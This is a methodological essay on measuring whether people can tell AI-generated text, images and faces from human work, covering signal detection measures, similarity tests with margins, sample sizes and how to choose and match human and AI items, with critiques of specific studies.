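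Real judges probably shift less than this, and not always in the direction the formula predicts. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches without being told how many were fabricated. Some people got 16 fabricated speeches and others got four. Those who got 16 were 5.8 percentage points less accurate on the fabricated speeches and 7.2 points more accurate on the real ones, so they were less inclined to answer "fabricated" even though it was usually the right answer. Perhaps they expected a more even mix and reserved the label for the least convincing speeches. People who search simulated baggage X-rays tend to shift the other way, becoming less inclined to report a weapon when weapons are rare. Feedback seems to explain part of the difference, since searchers who learn the right answers can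 work out how common weapons are.

Telling judges what share of the items is AI-made also affects their answers. Participants in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* heard that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one. Only 21.6% flagged the deepfake alone, so the study concludes that most people cannot identify one. But at most slightly more than half of the participants flagged exactly one video, so roughly 40% of those who did were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that participants had some ability to tell but flagged videos readily (a low criterion), although the deepfake was always the fourth video, which may have helped or hurt them.

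Taking a test also makes people suspicious at first. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants began by calling 63% of the images fake, but did so less after a few images. A test in which each person judges only one or two items would mostly collect answers from this early phase. With texts, people may lean the other way. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found that their 214 participants were right about 59% of the time and had a slight tendency to answer "human".

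The simplest approach is to make half of the items AI-generated, tell every judge so, and report H and F separately. If the claim concerns readers who don't know how much of what they read is AI text, the researcher may prefer not to tell judges the share. The detection rate then applies only to that situation, and d′ is the only measure with much chance of applying to others.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

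The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of AI items and of human items have the same spread, which is often untrue. Researchers can detect unequal spreads from confidence ratings, but not from a single hit rate and false alarm rate.

Imagine that judges rate each text "surely human", "probably human", "probably AI" or "surely AI", and that human texts vary twice as much as AI texts in how AI-like they seem. The researcher can then count answers as "AI" in three ways, from strict to lenient:

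| Ratings counted as "AI" | Hits | False alarms | d′ by the usual formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Surely AI" only | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| "Probably AI" and "surely AI" | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Everything except "surely human" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for all possible criteria. Pure guessing gives a diagonal line, with an area of one half under it. If the spreads were equal, every row would give the same d′. Here d′ ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers whose judges answered "AI" only when they were sure would conclude that the judges could not tell the texts apart.

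To correct for this, the researcher plots z(H) against z(F). If both sources produce bell curves, the points lie on a straight line, and its slope, s, is the spread of the human impressions divided by the spread of the AI impressions. In the example, z(H) rises by 2 while z(F) rises by 1, so s is 2. A measure called d_a then takes the place of d′:

```
d_a = √[ 2 / (1 + s²) ] × [ z(H) − s z(F) ]
```

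d_a is now 0.63 in all three rows. The area under the curve is Φ(d_a/√2), or 67%, which is also the score these judges would get in 2-AFC.

Even d_a fails to detect a difference when the AI texts all make the same middling impression and the human ones scatter on both sides of it, which is the case that produced misleading results in one type of triangle test. Here d_a is zero and the area is one half. A claim of indistinguishability therefore requires a slope close to 1 as well as a d_a close to zero.

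Without ratings, a researcher can get a second point on the curve by telling another group of judges that a different share of the items is AI, to shift their criterion. Collecting ratings avoids the need for a second group. Ivory and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-point scale after every answer. Combined with the answers, these ratings give a ten-step scale from "surely human" to "surely AI". But they used the ratings to plot a different curve, which shows whether people are more confident when they are right. The area under that curve was 0.59 for faces, which does not measure how well people told the faces apart.

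### Worse than guessing

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 White American adults 100 White faces each, half photographs and half made by the image generator StyleGAN2. The participants judged 66% of the AI faces to be human and 51% of the real ones. Their average d′ was −0.49. Miller and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid with 315 people and found a d′ of −0.59 for White faces. There was no such effect for non-White faces, as participants judged about half of both the AI and the real ones to be human.

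Miller and colleagues call this hyperrealism. They suggest that the generator, which learned mostly from White faces, makes White faces that are unusually average, and that people mistake this for a sign of a real person. They identified facial attributes that differ between the real and generated faces and that participants misinterpreted. A machine learning model that used the same attributes classified the faces with high accuracy.

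A bias towards one answer cannot produce a negative d′. Judges who perceive no difference have equal hit and false alarm rates, however rarely they answer "AI", so their d′ is zero apart from sampling error. These participants, like the judges misled by spelling mistakes, saw a difference and mislabeled it. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with faces from StyleGAN3, a later version. Its untrained control groups had a d′ of −0.49 and −0.47 on single faces. In a 2-AFC test, which the criterion does not affect, other controls chose correctly only 42% of the time. In some Turing-style tests, judges have similarly identified chatbots as human more often than they did actual people.

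Researchers don't always recognize such results as a failure of indistinguishability. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* includes an experiment with unfamiliar faces in which people called 62% of the real images real and only 20% of the synthetic ones synthetic. That is a d′ of about −0.54, as far from zero as the lecturers' score with AI texts. The synthetic images fooled people by looking more real than the photographs. That is what a fraudster cares about, but anyone who learned of the pattern could reverse their answers and do fairly well.

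A low detection rate alone does not show whether people can tell AI output from human work. Ramos lists a study by Alkhofi in which 20 language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations, significantly below 50%. If they also labeled 28% of the human translations as machine output, they could not tell the two apart and seldom answered "machine". If they labeled 60% of the human translations that way, they perceived a large difference but confused which was which. Distinguishing these cases requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of human translations they labeled as machine output.

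Hyperrealism depends on how the faces are compared as well as on the AI faces themselves. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator, and found no hyperrealism. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, used poor-quality webcam photographs as the real faces and had ChatGPT-4o make faces in roughly the same style. In the first study, 68 people saw pairs that differed in race and gender. In the second, 101 people saw the same faces in pairs matched on both. Most people took the AI faces for real in both studies, but the effect was significantly stronger with matched pairs, and it was not limited to White faces. Matching items is usually good practice, but Gauthier's explanation is that here it made the slightly more polished look of the AI faces stand out, and people took polish for a sign of a real photograph.

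Most of Gauthier's participants had a d′ far from zero, either positive or negative, and whether they attached the right labels depended on their general ability to recognize objects. If half of a panel has a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of −1, the panel averages 50% even though every member can tell AI from human work. But an absolute d′ above zero doesn't by itself show that someone can tell, because guessing on 40 AI and 40 human faces gives about 0.2 on average.

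### What training changes

Training can raise the detection rate by making people better at telling AI faces from real ones or just more inclined to answer "AI". Gray and colleagues gave some participants five minutes of training that pointed out typical flaws in AI faces and included feedback on practice faces. Trained ordinary participants recognized 51% of the AI faces, against 31% in a separate untrained group. Their d′ was higher (−0.07 against −0.49), but their c was also lower (0.00 against 0.34). By the formulas above, the change in criterion accounts for more than half of the gain in detection.

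Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 analysts who work for the US government. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online training session with 50 AI images and seven real ones, and then judged 40 more. The researchers split the test images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the training and set B after, and the other group saw set B first, so that an easier set could not make the training look more effective than it was. The experiment produced 2,544 judgments.

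Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = .003). The criterion (c) moved by −0.12, slightly towards answering "AI", but this change was not significant (p = .230). The 95% intervals, estimated from the p-values, are roughly 0.13 to 0.59 for the change in d′ and −0.32 to 0.08 for the change in c. The analysts almost certainly got better at telling the images apart, and they may also have become somewhat more inclined to answer "AI".

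Kamali and colleagues emphasize a different result, a gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy that came mainly from real images (14 points). These figures appear to be a mistake, because they are the interaction term of a regression and do not measure the effect of training. In this design, the interaction term equals twice the difference in average accuracy between set A and set B. The regression's other coefficients show that analysts' accuracy was five or six points higher after training, rising from about 72% to 78% on set A and from 68% to 73% on set B. Averaged over both sets, hits rose from about 78% to 86% and false alarms fell from 36% to 33%, so most of the improvement was on AI images. The signal detection analysis does not have the interaction term's problem, since it averages over the two orders.

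If the agency had looked only at how many AI images its analysts caught, it would have seen a gain of eight points. The analysts could have achieved the same gain with no improvement in d′, just by answering "AI" more often. Their false alarms would then have risen from 36% to about 48%, so they would have rejected nearly half of all genuine photographs. Something like this has happened in other training studies. Kamali and colleagues cite one by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on AI faces and fell by 5 on real ones.

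The experiment cannot show how much of the rise in d′ came from the training session, because every analyst had judged 40 images before the second round and that practice may have helped. A control group that spent the half hour on something else would have separated the effect of training from the effect of practice.

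## Showing that a difference is small enough

A difference test starts from the assumption that judges perceive no difference, so weak data make it easier to claim that AI output is indistinguishable from human work. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) gives an example in its teaching scripts for sensR. Fifteen judges take a triangle test, and the true d′ is 2, a difference that would give 92% correct answers in 2-AFC. The panel needs nine correct answers for significance but has only about a 62% chance of getting them. Nearly four in ten such studies would miss this large difference, and researchers could then report that people cannot tell the difference.

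### Reversing the burden of proof

A similarity test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out. With pc for the probability of a correct answer and pg for the guessing rate, as before, Christensen writes pc0 for the value of pc at the margin:

```
difference test     null: pc = pg       alternative: pc > pg
similarity test     null: pc ≥ pc0      alternative: pc < pc0
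```

If the researcher states the margin as a proportion of discriminators, pd0, the corresponding proportion of correct answers is pc0 = pg + pd0(1 − pg), where pg is the probability of guessing correctly. If the researcher states the margin as a d′, the task's psychometric function converts it to pc0.

Suppose the judges give x correct answers out of n. The exact p-value is the probability of x or fewer correct answers if the difference is exactly as large as the margin:

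```
p = P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) pc0^i (1 − pc0)^(n − i)      for i = 0, 1, …, x
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i judgments out of n. A p-value below 0.05 supports the conclusion that the difference is smaller than the margin.

An exact 90% confidence interval leads to the same decision. Its upper limit is the success rate at which x or fewer correct answers would have a probability of 5%. If this limit is below pc0, the similarity test is significant at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% beyond each end and the test uses only the upper end.

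A small study can no longer pass just because it is small when it uses a similarity test, since its upper limit will be too high. But a careless study can still pass. Judges who click through without reading score close to the guessing rate, so a study with a thousand of them would pass almost any similarity test. A panel therefore also needs a positive control, a comparison with a known difference that the judges ought to detect.

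### Forty correct out of a hundred

Most of DTU's similarity testing examples use the triangle test, where guesses are correct about a third of the time. The p-values below come from the exact formulas.

| Correct answers | Margin (discriminators) | p, difference test | p, similarity test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 100 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 40 of 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 42 of 100 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
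| 80 of 200 | 25% | 0.03 | 0.003 |

With a margin of 20%, 40 correct answers out of 100 pass neither test. The 90% interval for the success rate runs from about 32% to 49%, so the share of discriminators could be anything from zero to 23%. The experiment was too small to show either that judges perceive a difference or that the difference is acceptably small.

With a margin of 25%, the same data pass the similarity test. With 100 judgments at this margin, every possible result passes exactly one of the two tests. Up to 41 correct answers support similarity and 42 or more support a difference, so a single lucky guess can change the conclusion.

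The panel with 80 correct answers out of 200 has the same 40% success rate and passes both tests. The two results are compatible because the interval for its share of discriminators runs from about 1% to 19%. This is good evidence that judges perceive some difference and very good evidence that the difference is below the margin. A researcher should report both findings, because "indistinguishable" alone would leave out the first.

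A margin of 25% discriminators in a triangle test is generous, because it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, or 85% correct answers in 2-AFC. DTU's script includes a stricter example, with a margin of d′ = 0.5 and 40 correct answers out of 100 in 3-AFC. The p-value is about 0.06, so the test narrowly fails to show that the difference is below the margin. The upper limit for d′ is just over 0.5, whereas the same 40 correct answers in a triangle test would give an upper limit of 1.4.

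### How many judgments it takes

The power of a similarity test is the probability that it passes when the difference is smaller than the margin. The table gives the approximate number of judgments needed for 90% power if judges perceive no difference. The numbers are for a test with a 5% risk of passing a difference as large as the margin.

| Margin as d′ | Same margin as 2-AFC accuracy | Judgments in 2-AFC | Judgments in a triangle test |
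| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 55% | 860 | 230,000 |
| 0.36 | 60% | 215 | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 110 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 76% | 31 | 285 |

Halving the distance between the margin and the guessing rate takes about four times as many judgments. In a triangle test, halving the margin's d′ takes much more than four times as many, because the success rate barely changes when d′ is small. A tetrad test needs roughly a quarter as many judgments as a triangle test, but that is still about 57,000 judgments for the smallest margin in the table. In practice, only forced choice can show that a difference is very small. If the claim is that people notice no difference of any kind, the researcher needs an odd-one-out test and has to accept a wider margin or find a very large panel.

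All these numbers assume independent judgments, and several answers from one person usually give less information than the same number from different people. Pass marks must also be whole numbers, so power doesn't rise smoothly with the number of judgments. With a 60% margin in 2-AFC, 214 judgments give slightly more power than 215, because the panel passes with at most 116 correct answers in both cases. These jumps can make published tables differ by a few judgments. DTU finds that 1,178 judgments are enough for a triangle test for which an international standard from 2004 lists 1,181.

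Assuming no difference at all is optimistic. Suppose a researcher collects 860 paired judgments to show that accuracy is below 55%. The test succeeds only if about 52% or fewer of the answers are correct. Power is 90% if there is no difference, but it falls to about 55% if the true accuracy is 52%, which is still within the margin. Restoring 90% power would then take about 2,400 judgments. The loss is larger in one of DTU's planning examples, a triangle test with 100 judgments and a margin of 25% discriminators. Its power is 96% if there are no discriminators but only 15% if the true proportion is 20%. Anyone who expects a small difference should include it in the power calculation.

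An ordinary similarity test can miss judges who perceive a difference but mislabel it, since a score of 30% passes easily. For 2-AFC, the researcher can fix this by adding a second margin below the guessing rate. The researcher must then show that accuracy is between 45% and 55%, which means that the whole 90% interval must lie within that range. This raises the number of judgments needed from 860 to nearly 1,100.

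### Choosing the margin

Christensen says only that "subject matter considerations and possibly power computations" will guide the choice of margin. Power calculations are a poor place to start. A researcher with money for 100 triangle judgments may prefer a margin of 25% discriminators because the test will probably pass, whereas a margin of d′ = 0.5 gives a power of only about 11%. The higher power doesn't show that a difference just under 25% is harmless. If the budget is too small for the margin that the purpose requires, the researcher should use a more sensitive task or make a weaker claim.

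The right margin depends on the purpose, because the same score can be too low for one use and too high for another. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) reports on three online quizzes that had collected 139,152 human-or-AI judgments by July 2026. Average accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 69.8%, and the university concludes that people don't do well enough for "it looks AI-generated" to count as proof. That is surely right when the aim is to accuse a student or a reviewer. In the quiz on hotel reviews, accuracy was 64.8% over 7,066 responses, each covering 15 reviews. Those readers were wrong about roughly one review in three, but a travel website with a margin of 60% would still have to conclude that readers can tell AI reviews from human ones.

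A high upper limit can make a result look more reassuring than it is. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a language model had written justifications for moral and non-moral choices. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. That figure is a convenient landmark in a task with two answers because it is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, but it would be a very lax margin for indistinguishability. Participants would average 75% if half of them could always tell the two sources apart and the other half guessed.

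A difference that people already accept can often guide the choice of margin. The travel website may publish reviews by both guests and staff, and readers may be content with the mixture. If a panel can tell the two apart with a d′ of 0.3, the website has a reason to use 0.3 as its margin for AI reviews. This reasoning fails if readers would object to AI reviews on principle, because even a few readers noticing could then be a problem.

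Failing that, conventional labels can help in choosing a margin. DTU describes a d′ of 0.2 as "almost indistinguishable", 1 as "confusable" and 4 as an obvious difference. In 2-AFC, a d′ of 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%, so a margin of 55% or 56% fits the ordinary meaning of "indistinguishable" quite well, but a margin of d′ = 1 does not.

It is usually best to state the margin as a d′, because the same proportion of discriminators corresponds to different levels of sensitivity in different tasks. Accuracy also depends on the task, since 55% correct is a d′ of 0.18 in 2-AFC but 0.25 in a single-item test without bias. However, accuracy is easier to explain, and it works well if the test closely resembles the situation in which people will encounter the AI output.

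A margin for a panel's average result does not measure how well its best members do. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) asked 69 translators to rate three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators distinguished the stories correctly, and almost as many reached the opposite conclusion. Opposite answers like these cancel out in the average, so the AI stories might pass a similarity test based on the average of a larger panel of the same kind. A publisher who worries about the few readers who can tell the difference needs a margin for individual readers and enough judgments from each to test it.

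### Fixing it before the data arrive

A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the result can always pass, by setting it just above the upper confidence limit. For 40 correct answers out of 100 in a triangle test, any margin above 23% discriminators would pass. Even 12 out of 30 would pass with a margin of 36%, and the paper could truthfully report a significant similarity test. The 5% error rate holds only if the margin, the scale, the task and the decision to use one margin or two do not depend on the result. A dated public plan is the simplest way to prove that all of them were chosen beforehand.

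Critics of similarity tests object that any margin is arbitrary. They say nobody can explain why 55% is acceptable and 56% is not, and that a company can choose a margin that suits its product. Companies could do that, but a difference test doesn't prevent it. A difference test also has a margin, which depends on the size of the panel and is harder for critics to challenge because it isn't stated. For example, the study with 15 judges would miss a d′ of 2 nearly four times out of ten, which readers would not guess from the phrase "no significant difference".

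Without a margin, the same two sources of text could also be called "indistinguishable" in a small study and "distinguishable" in a large one. Two sources are unlikely to be exactly alike, and with 100,000 independent judgments, a score of 50.5% in 2-AFC would be significantly above guessing.

The objection is strongest when reasonable margins give different answers, as 20% and 25% do for the panel with 40 correct answers. The upper limit is then more useful than the verdict, because it doesn't depend on a margin and readers can compare it with whatever margin suits their purpose. Which side should have to prove its case is a separate question, and the answer may change when the danger is that AI output passes as human.

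### The news study

*Can Humans Tell?* did not set a margin, although its 2,318 judgments sound like enough to meet a strict one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked participants to rate news texts on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human), then compared the average ratings of machine and human texts.

A slider has no guessing rate, so only the gap between the average ratings for human and machine texts shows whether readers can tell them apart. The researchers treat the slider's midpoint as chance level and point out that the average for each of the six language models fell between 44 and 55. But if human texts had averaged 70, an average of 50 for machine texts would mean that readers could distinguish the two.

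The reported gap is 0.04 standard deviations. If ratings rise linearly with readers' impressions, the gap also estimates d′. With equal numbers of judgments for human and machine texts, the upper limit of the 90% interval would be about 0.1, which corresponds to 53% correct in 2-AFC, so the study would have passed a similarity test with a margin of 55%.

However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare models with one another. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human texts. The comparison between human and machine texts would then be about as precise as one with 180 judgments split evenly between the two.

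The published gap also appears to assume two groups of equal size. The study's test statistic, t = 0.87, gives a gap of 0.04 for equal groups but about 0.13 for groups of 46 and 2,272. If so, the upper limit is about 0.38, or 60% correct in 2-AFC, and the data do not rule out a difference clearly above a 55% margin.

Readers' actual sensitivity may be higher still. The researchers found that some participants rated everything low and others rated everything high. This widens the spread of the ratings and so shrinks the standardized gap between human and machine texts, even if each participant rates the human texts somewhat higher. Checking the human texts separately, as the researchers did, cannot show how sensitive readers are, because measuring sensitivity requires comparing ratings of human and machine texts.

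Any interval for this study is provisional because its counts conflict. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, they made at least 5,270 judgments, and the comparison between models implies 2,355 judgments of machine texts alone. Both figures exceed the stated total. The remaining evidence is a non-significant difference test with very few human texts, which is much too little to support the researchers' conclusion that machine text is "indistinguishable from human writing".

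### The short stories

In the main experiment of the Villanova study by Sears and Weisberg, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, 1,682 people only rated a story and did not guess who wrote it. Yet the news agency dpa's article *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* says that nearly 2,000 participants could not tell the difference.

The guesses come from 905 other people in two further experiments. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each person read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and had to identify the human-written one. This is a 2-AFC test. Il Foglio reports scores of 39% in one experiment and 52% in the other.

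The dpa article presents the lower score, "four in 10", as a sign that people cannot tell the difference, but guessing would average five in 10. If the 905 people were divided about equally between the experiments, guessing would produce a score this far from 50% less than once in 100,000 attempts. Even with only 100 people in that experiment, the result would be significant in a two-tailed test. The score converts to a d′ of about −0.4, which is as far from zero as the d′ of a panel that answered 61% correctly.

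So the readers in that experiment did perceive a difference between the stories, and tended to take ChatGPT's for the human one. The abstract of *Bot or not*, the preprint of the study, describes participants as "no better than chance", which is true but omits that one group did considerably worse. An ordinary similarity test would also have missed this, and the 39% would have passed easily. With a second margin at 45%, the experiment fails, because its 90% interval runs from about 35% to 43%.

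The score of 52% better supports a claim of indistinguishability. With 450 people, its 90% interval would be about 48% to 56%. This rules out an accuracy of 60% but not quite 55%. To rule out 55%, the experiment would have needed about 750 people with the same score. An editor who set the margin at 60% could reasonably accept this result for the stories in the experiment.

If the groups were equal, the 13-point gap between the two experiments would also be too large to explain by chance in sampling readers. Something else must then have differed, perhaps the stories, and having a larger panel read the same few stories would not show which score better reflects ChatGPT's fiction in general.

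## Choosing human and AI samples for a fair comparison

In March 2026 the New York Times published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", a quiz with five pairs of short passages. In each pair, a human author such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula K. Le Guin wrote one passage and AI wrote the other. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages, and concludes that "the writing gap has closed".

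The quiz told readers to "choose the sample you like better", as quoted in *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026), which they can do whether or not they know which passage is the AI's. FlowingData (2026), a data visualization website, wrote that "it's hard to tell the difference in the examples", but the Times had not tested whether readers could tell the difference. With this many readers, 54% is far enough from an even split to show that they perceived some difference between the passages, unless the AI's passage appeared more often in the spot on the screen that people tend to click.

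Readers in the Times quiz may still have been guessing which passage was human. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they first decide which passage sounds human and then like it better. Those who chose the AI's passage would then have mistaken it for the human one. This is plausible, since readers in *Bot or not* gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, but a preference score cannot show whether anyone made such a guess. The Times could have found out by asking a second group which passage the AI wrote. The journalism magazine CJR asked its readers to identify ChatGPT's work in a quiz on the opening lines of five news stories, and nearly 1,500 responses averaged 59.87% correct.

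### Many readers, few passages

Whichever question the Times had asked, five pairs would reveal little about AI writing in general. The uncertainty of an average score has two parts:

```
SE² ≈ s² / k  +  p(1 − p) / N
```

Here p is the average score, N is the number of judgments, k is the number of items (or pairs) and s is the standard deviation of the items' own scores. The formula leaves out differences between judges. Having more readers take the quiz shrinks the second part of the formula but not the first. With 86,000 readers, the second part adds less than half a percentage point to the margin of error.

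Some items are much harder to judge than others. In the main experiment of *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, which had 37,568 participants, the share of correct answers ranged from 32% to 99% for individual AI images and from 28% to 92% for individual photographs. The published confidence interval for the average AI image implies that s was about 15 points. If the Times's pairs varied as much, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and the 54% would be consistent with anything from 41% to 67% for AI passages in general. Reducing the margin to three points would take nearly 100 pairs.

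For a given number of judgments, it is therefore better to use many items and collect only a few judgments of each. In the texture study by Xu and colleagues, 4,800 paired judgments covered 9,509 different images, so hardly any image appeared twice. The Times collected up to 430,000 choices about ten passages, arranged in five pairs. A statistical model that includes items can estimate s from the data, but five pairs are too few for a good estimate.

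### Random draws or the best of many

The formula also assumes that the items are random draws from each source, which they often aren't. For *Characterizing Photorealism*, the researchers generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 (about one in seven) that did not look AI-made at first glance.

Selection like this can greatly change the result. Suppose a generator's images have a d′ of 1 before selection, and the researcher's sense of what looks real correlates at 0.5 with the judges' impressions. If the researcher keeps the 15% of images that look most real to them, the average AI image moves about 0.8 units towards "seems human". The d′ falls to about 0.2, and accuracy in 2-AFC falls from 76% to about 56%, although the generator hasn't changed.

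In a second phase of the experiment, the researchers checked how their own choice of images affected the results. They generated at least 11 images from each of 39 prompts and showed participants all 482. They conclude that human curation significantly affects how accurately people distinguish AI images from photographs.

Picking the best AI items makes them harder to detect, so it strengthens a finding that people can tell AI output from human work. Participants in the main phase correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, although the researchers had already removed the obvious fakes. This is strong evidence that people could distinguish photographs from images made by the generators of early 2024. A score of 50% would have been weaker evidence that they couldn't, because the selection alone might have explained it.

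Dropping items after the judges have seen them also lowers the score. The 76% and 74% figures exclude every image that participants judged correctly more than 90% of the time, which were 68 AI images but only four photographs. If those 68 were among the 450, putting them back would raise the 76% to about 79%. The researchers state this rule and explain that they wanted to study images that left some doubt. But researchers testing indistinguishability cannot discard items because the judges got them right.

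Hand-picked items are appropriate when the claim is about someone who would pick them. A propagandist can generate twenty images and post the most convincing one, so a test of that threat should use images chosen the same way. The claim then covers the model and the person choosing from its outputs, not the model alone. In every case, the researcher should report how many outputs the model produced, how many went into the test, who chose them and by what rule. The human items should be selected and reported the same way, because comparing the AI's best work with a random sample of human work favors the AI.

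### What the model was asked to do

In a study of authors' voices described in a University of Michigan interview, readers' preferences depended on how the AI text was produced and who judged it. Readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred human text to AI output from simple prompts, but that often changed once the researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on a particular author's books. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, says the experts noticed generic writing in the prompted output, such as clichéd metaphors and feelings explained at too much length. Lay readers gave more weight to clarity and flow, and often rated the AI's writing higher even without fine-tuning.

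Dhillon attributes the experts' change of preference to fine-tuning, which teaches a model the author's rhythms and word choices, whereas a model given only a short prompt has to guess at the author's voice. Fine-tuning cost about $81 on average, compared with roughly $25,000 to pay a professional writer for the same amount of text.

A simple prompt probably makes AI text easier to detect, which raises judges' scores. If judges can detect this text, the finding applies to people who use simple prompts, and someone who spends $81 on fine-tuning may get a different result. Judges who cannot tell a fine-tuned model's text from an author's may still recognize a chatbot's default style. In live conversations, instructing the model to play a certain kind of person can have a similar effect to fine-tuning. The effect on detection is an inference, because the Michigan experiment measured only preference.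 It is consistent with follow-up interviews in which several writers said they were no longer sure they could spot AI.

A claim that AI can imitate "authors" needs to be tested on a sample of authors, because even a hundred passages in the style of one novelist would not show whether AI can imitate others. The fine-tuned model, for example, still had trouble reproducing the style of Tony Tulathimutte. Dhillon points out that Tulathimutte has written fewer books, which left less text to train on, and that his transgressive humor and sharp changes of tone are hard to reproduce.

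The researcher should publish the exact model version, the date of generation, the full prompt, the settings and any fine-tuning data, so that others can judge what the result covers. The researcher should also describe any changes people made to the output. Editing usually makes AI output harder to identify, because editors remove what looks artificial to them.

### Making sure the human work is human

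In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on political posts. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), 1,122 participants in two experiments saw pairs of posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. The researchers had 696 posts by social media users and 1,690 AI-generated imitations, far more items than most studies have. Participants correctly picked the AI post 58.6% of the time, a d′ of about 0.3.

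In SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello objects that the researchers only assumed humans had written the users' posts. He considers Botometer, a tool for identifying automated accounts, very unreliable for this purpose. A real person may also post text that an AI wrote.

AI text among the "human" posts pulls the score towards 50%, because judges can only guess when both posts in a pair come from an AI. If a fifth of the supposedly human posts were AI text, an overall score of 58.6% would mean about 61% on the genuine pairs, and if half were, about 67%. Nobody knows the true share, so the 58.6% is best read as a lower estimate of how well participants could tell AI posts from human ones.

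Researchers can keep AI text out of the human sample by using texts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but a reference to old news or an old phone may then reveal which items are human and raise the score. Commissioning new work from writers under supervision is safer, though it costs more and people may write differently when someone is watching. Whatever the method, researchers should report how they know that each human item was written by a person.

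Well-known human work also raises detection scores, since judges may recognize it. mleddy notes that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of the Times's passages at once. The website for *Characterizing Photorealism* let participants tick a box if they had seen an image before, and the researchers excluded those judgments, which made up 2% of the total. Of the excluded judgments, 62% were of real images. The image people recognized most often was a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr.

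The quality of the human work can raise or lower a detection score. Clumsy human texts are easier to identify if judges expect AI writing to be polished, but they mislead judges who associate polish with humans, much as the poor webcam photographs misled people in Gauthier's experiments with faces. The effect is clearer when judges are asked which work they prefer, because weak human work makes the AI look good. A study should therefore describe who did the human work, how experienced they were and how much time they had.

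### Length, topic and layout

Judges can sometimes identify the AI's items without paying attention to the writing or the picture. For example, if the AI's review is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a judge who always picks the longer review will be right 80% of the time. Before recruiting a panel, the researcher should test how often a few crude rules like this one correctly identify the AI's items.

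| Unmatched feature | Effect on the score | What to do and report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Raises it if judges notice the pattern | Ask the AI for the same range of lengths and report both averages |
| Headings, bullet points, typographic quotation marks | Raises it | Use one layout for all items and say what was removed |
| Topics more common in one source | Raises it | Pair items by topic and list the topics |
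| Topics that vary equally within both sources | Lowers it in odd-one-out tests | Use one topic per set of items |
| Image size, cropping, file compression | Raises it | Process all images in the same way and describe the steps |

Matching the human and AI samples is right for features that come from the researcher's procedure. Whether to match features that belong to the source depends on the claim being tested. Participants in the PNAS study more often took negative posts for human and positive ones for AI. If a chatbot tends to write cheerful posts, giving both sources the same mix of moods would probably lower participants' scores. Matching on mood suits a claim about a campaign that can ask its chatbot for angry posts, but it would be wrong for a claim about what the chatbot writes when nobody specifies a mood.

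Matching can also give the AI too much help. The Times had the AI choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version, so the idea for each AI passage came from a human author. That tests whether AI can rewrite a good passage in a way people like, which is easier than writing one from scratch. A neutral brief, such as "a traveler arrives in a strange city", keeps the topics alike without showing the AI how the author handled them. With images, researchers can match the type of scene. Kamali and colleagues paired real and AI images by pose complexity in their training study, and Xu and colleagues compared only images from the same subject category.

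Short items lower the score, even when both sources have the same length, because they give judges less to go on. FlowingData makes this point about the Times quiz and expects that longer passages would favor human writers, at least for now. Signal detection theory gives a rough upper limit on the gain from adding paragraphs. If each paragraph has a d′ of 0.3 and the paragraphs provide independent evidence, a perfect reader of n paragraphs has a d′ of 0.3 × √n. In 2-AFC, accuracy would rise from 58% with one paragraph to 75% with ten. Real readers forget, and an author's paragraphs resemble one another, so the actual gain would be smaller. But longer works also contain evidence that no single paragraph has. Dhillon expects AI to be able to imitate style in longer work too, and sees keeping plot and character coherent across a whole book as the harder problem.

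### A blank comparison

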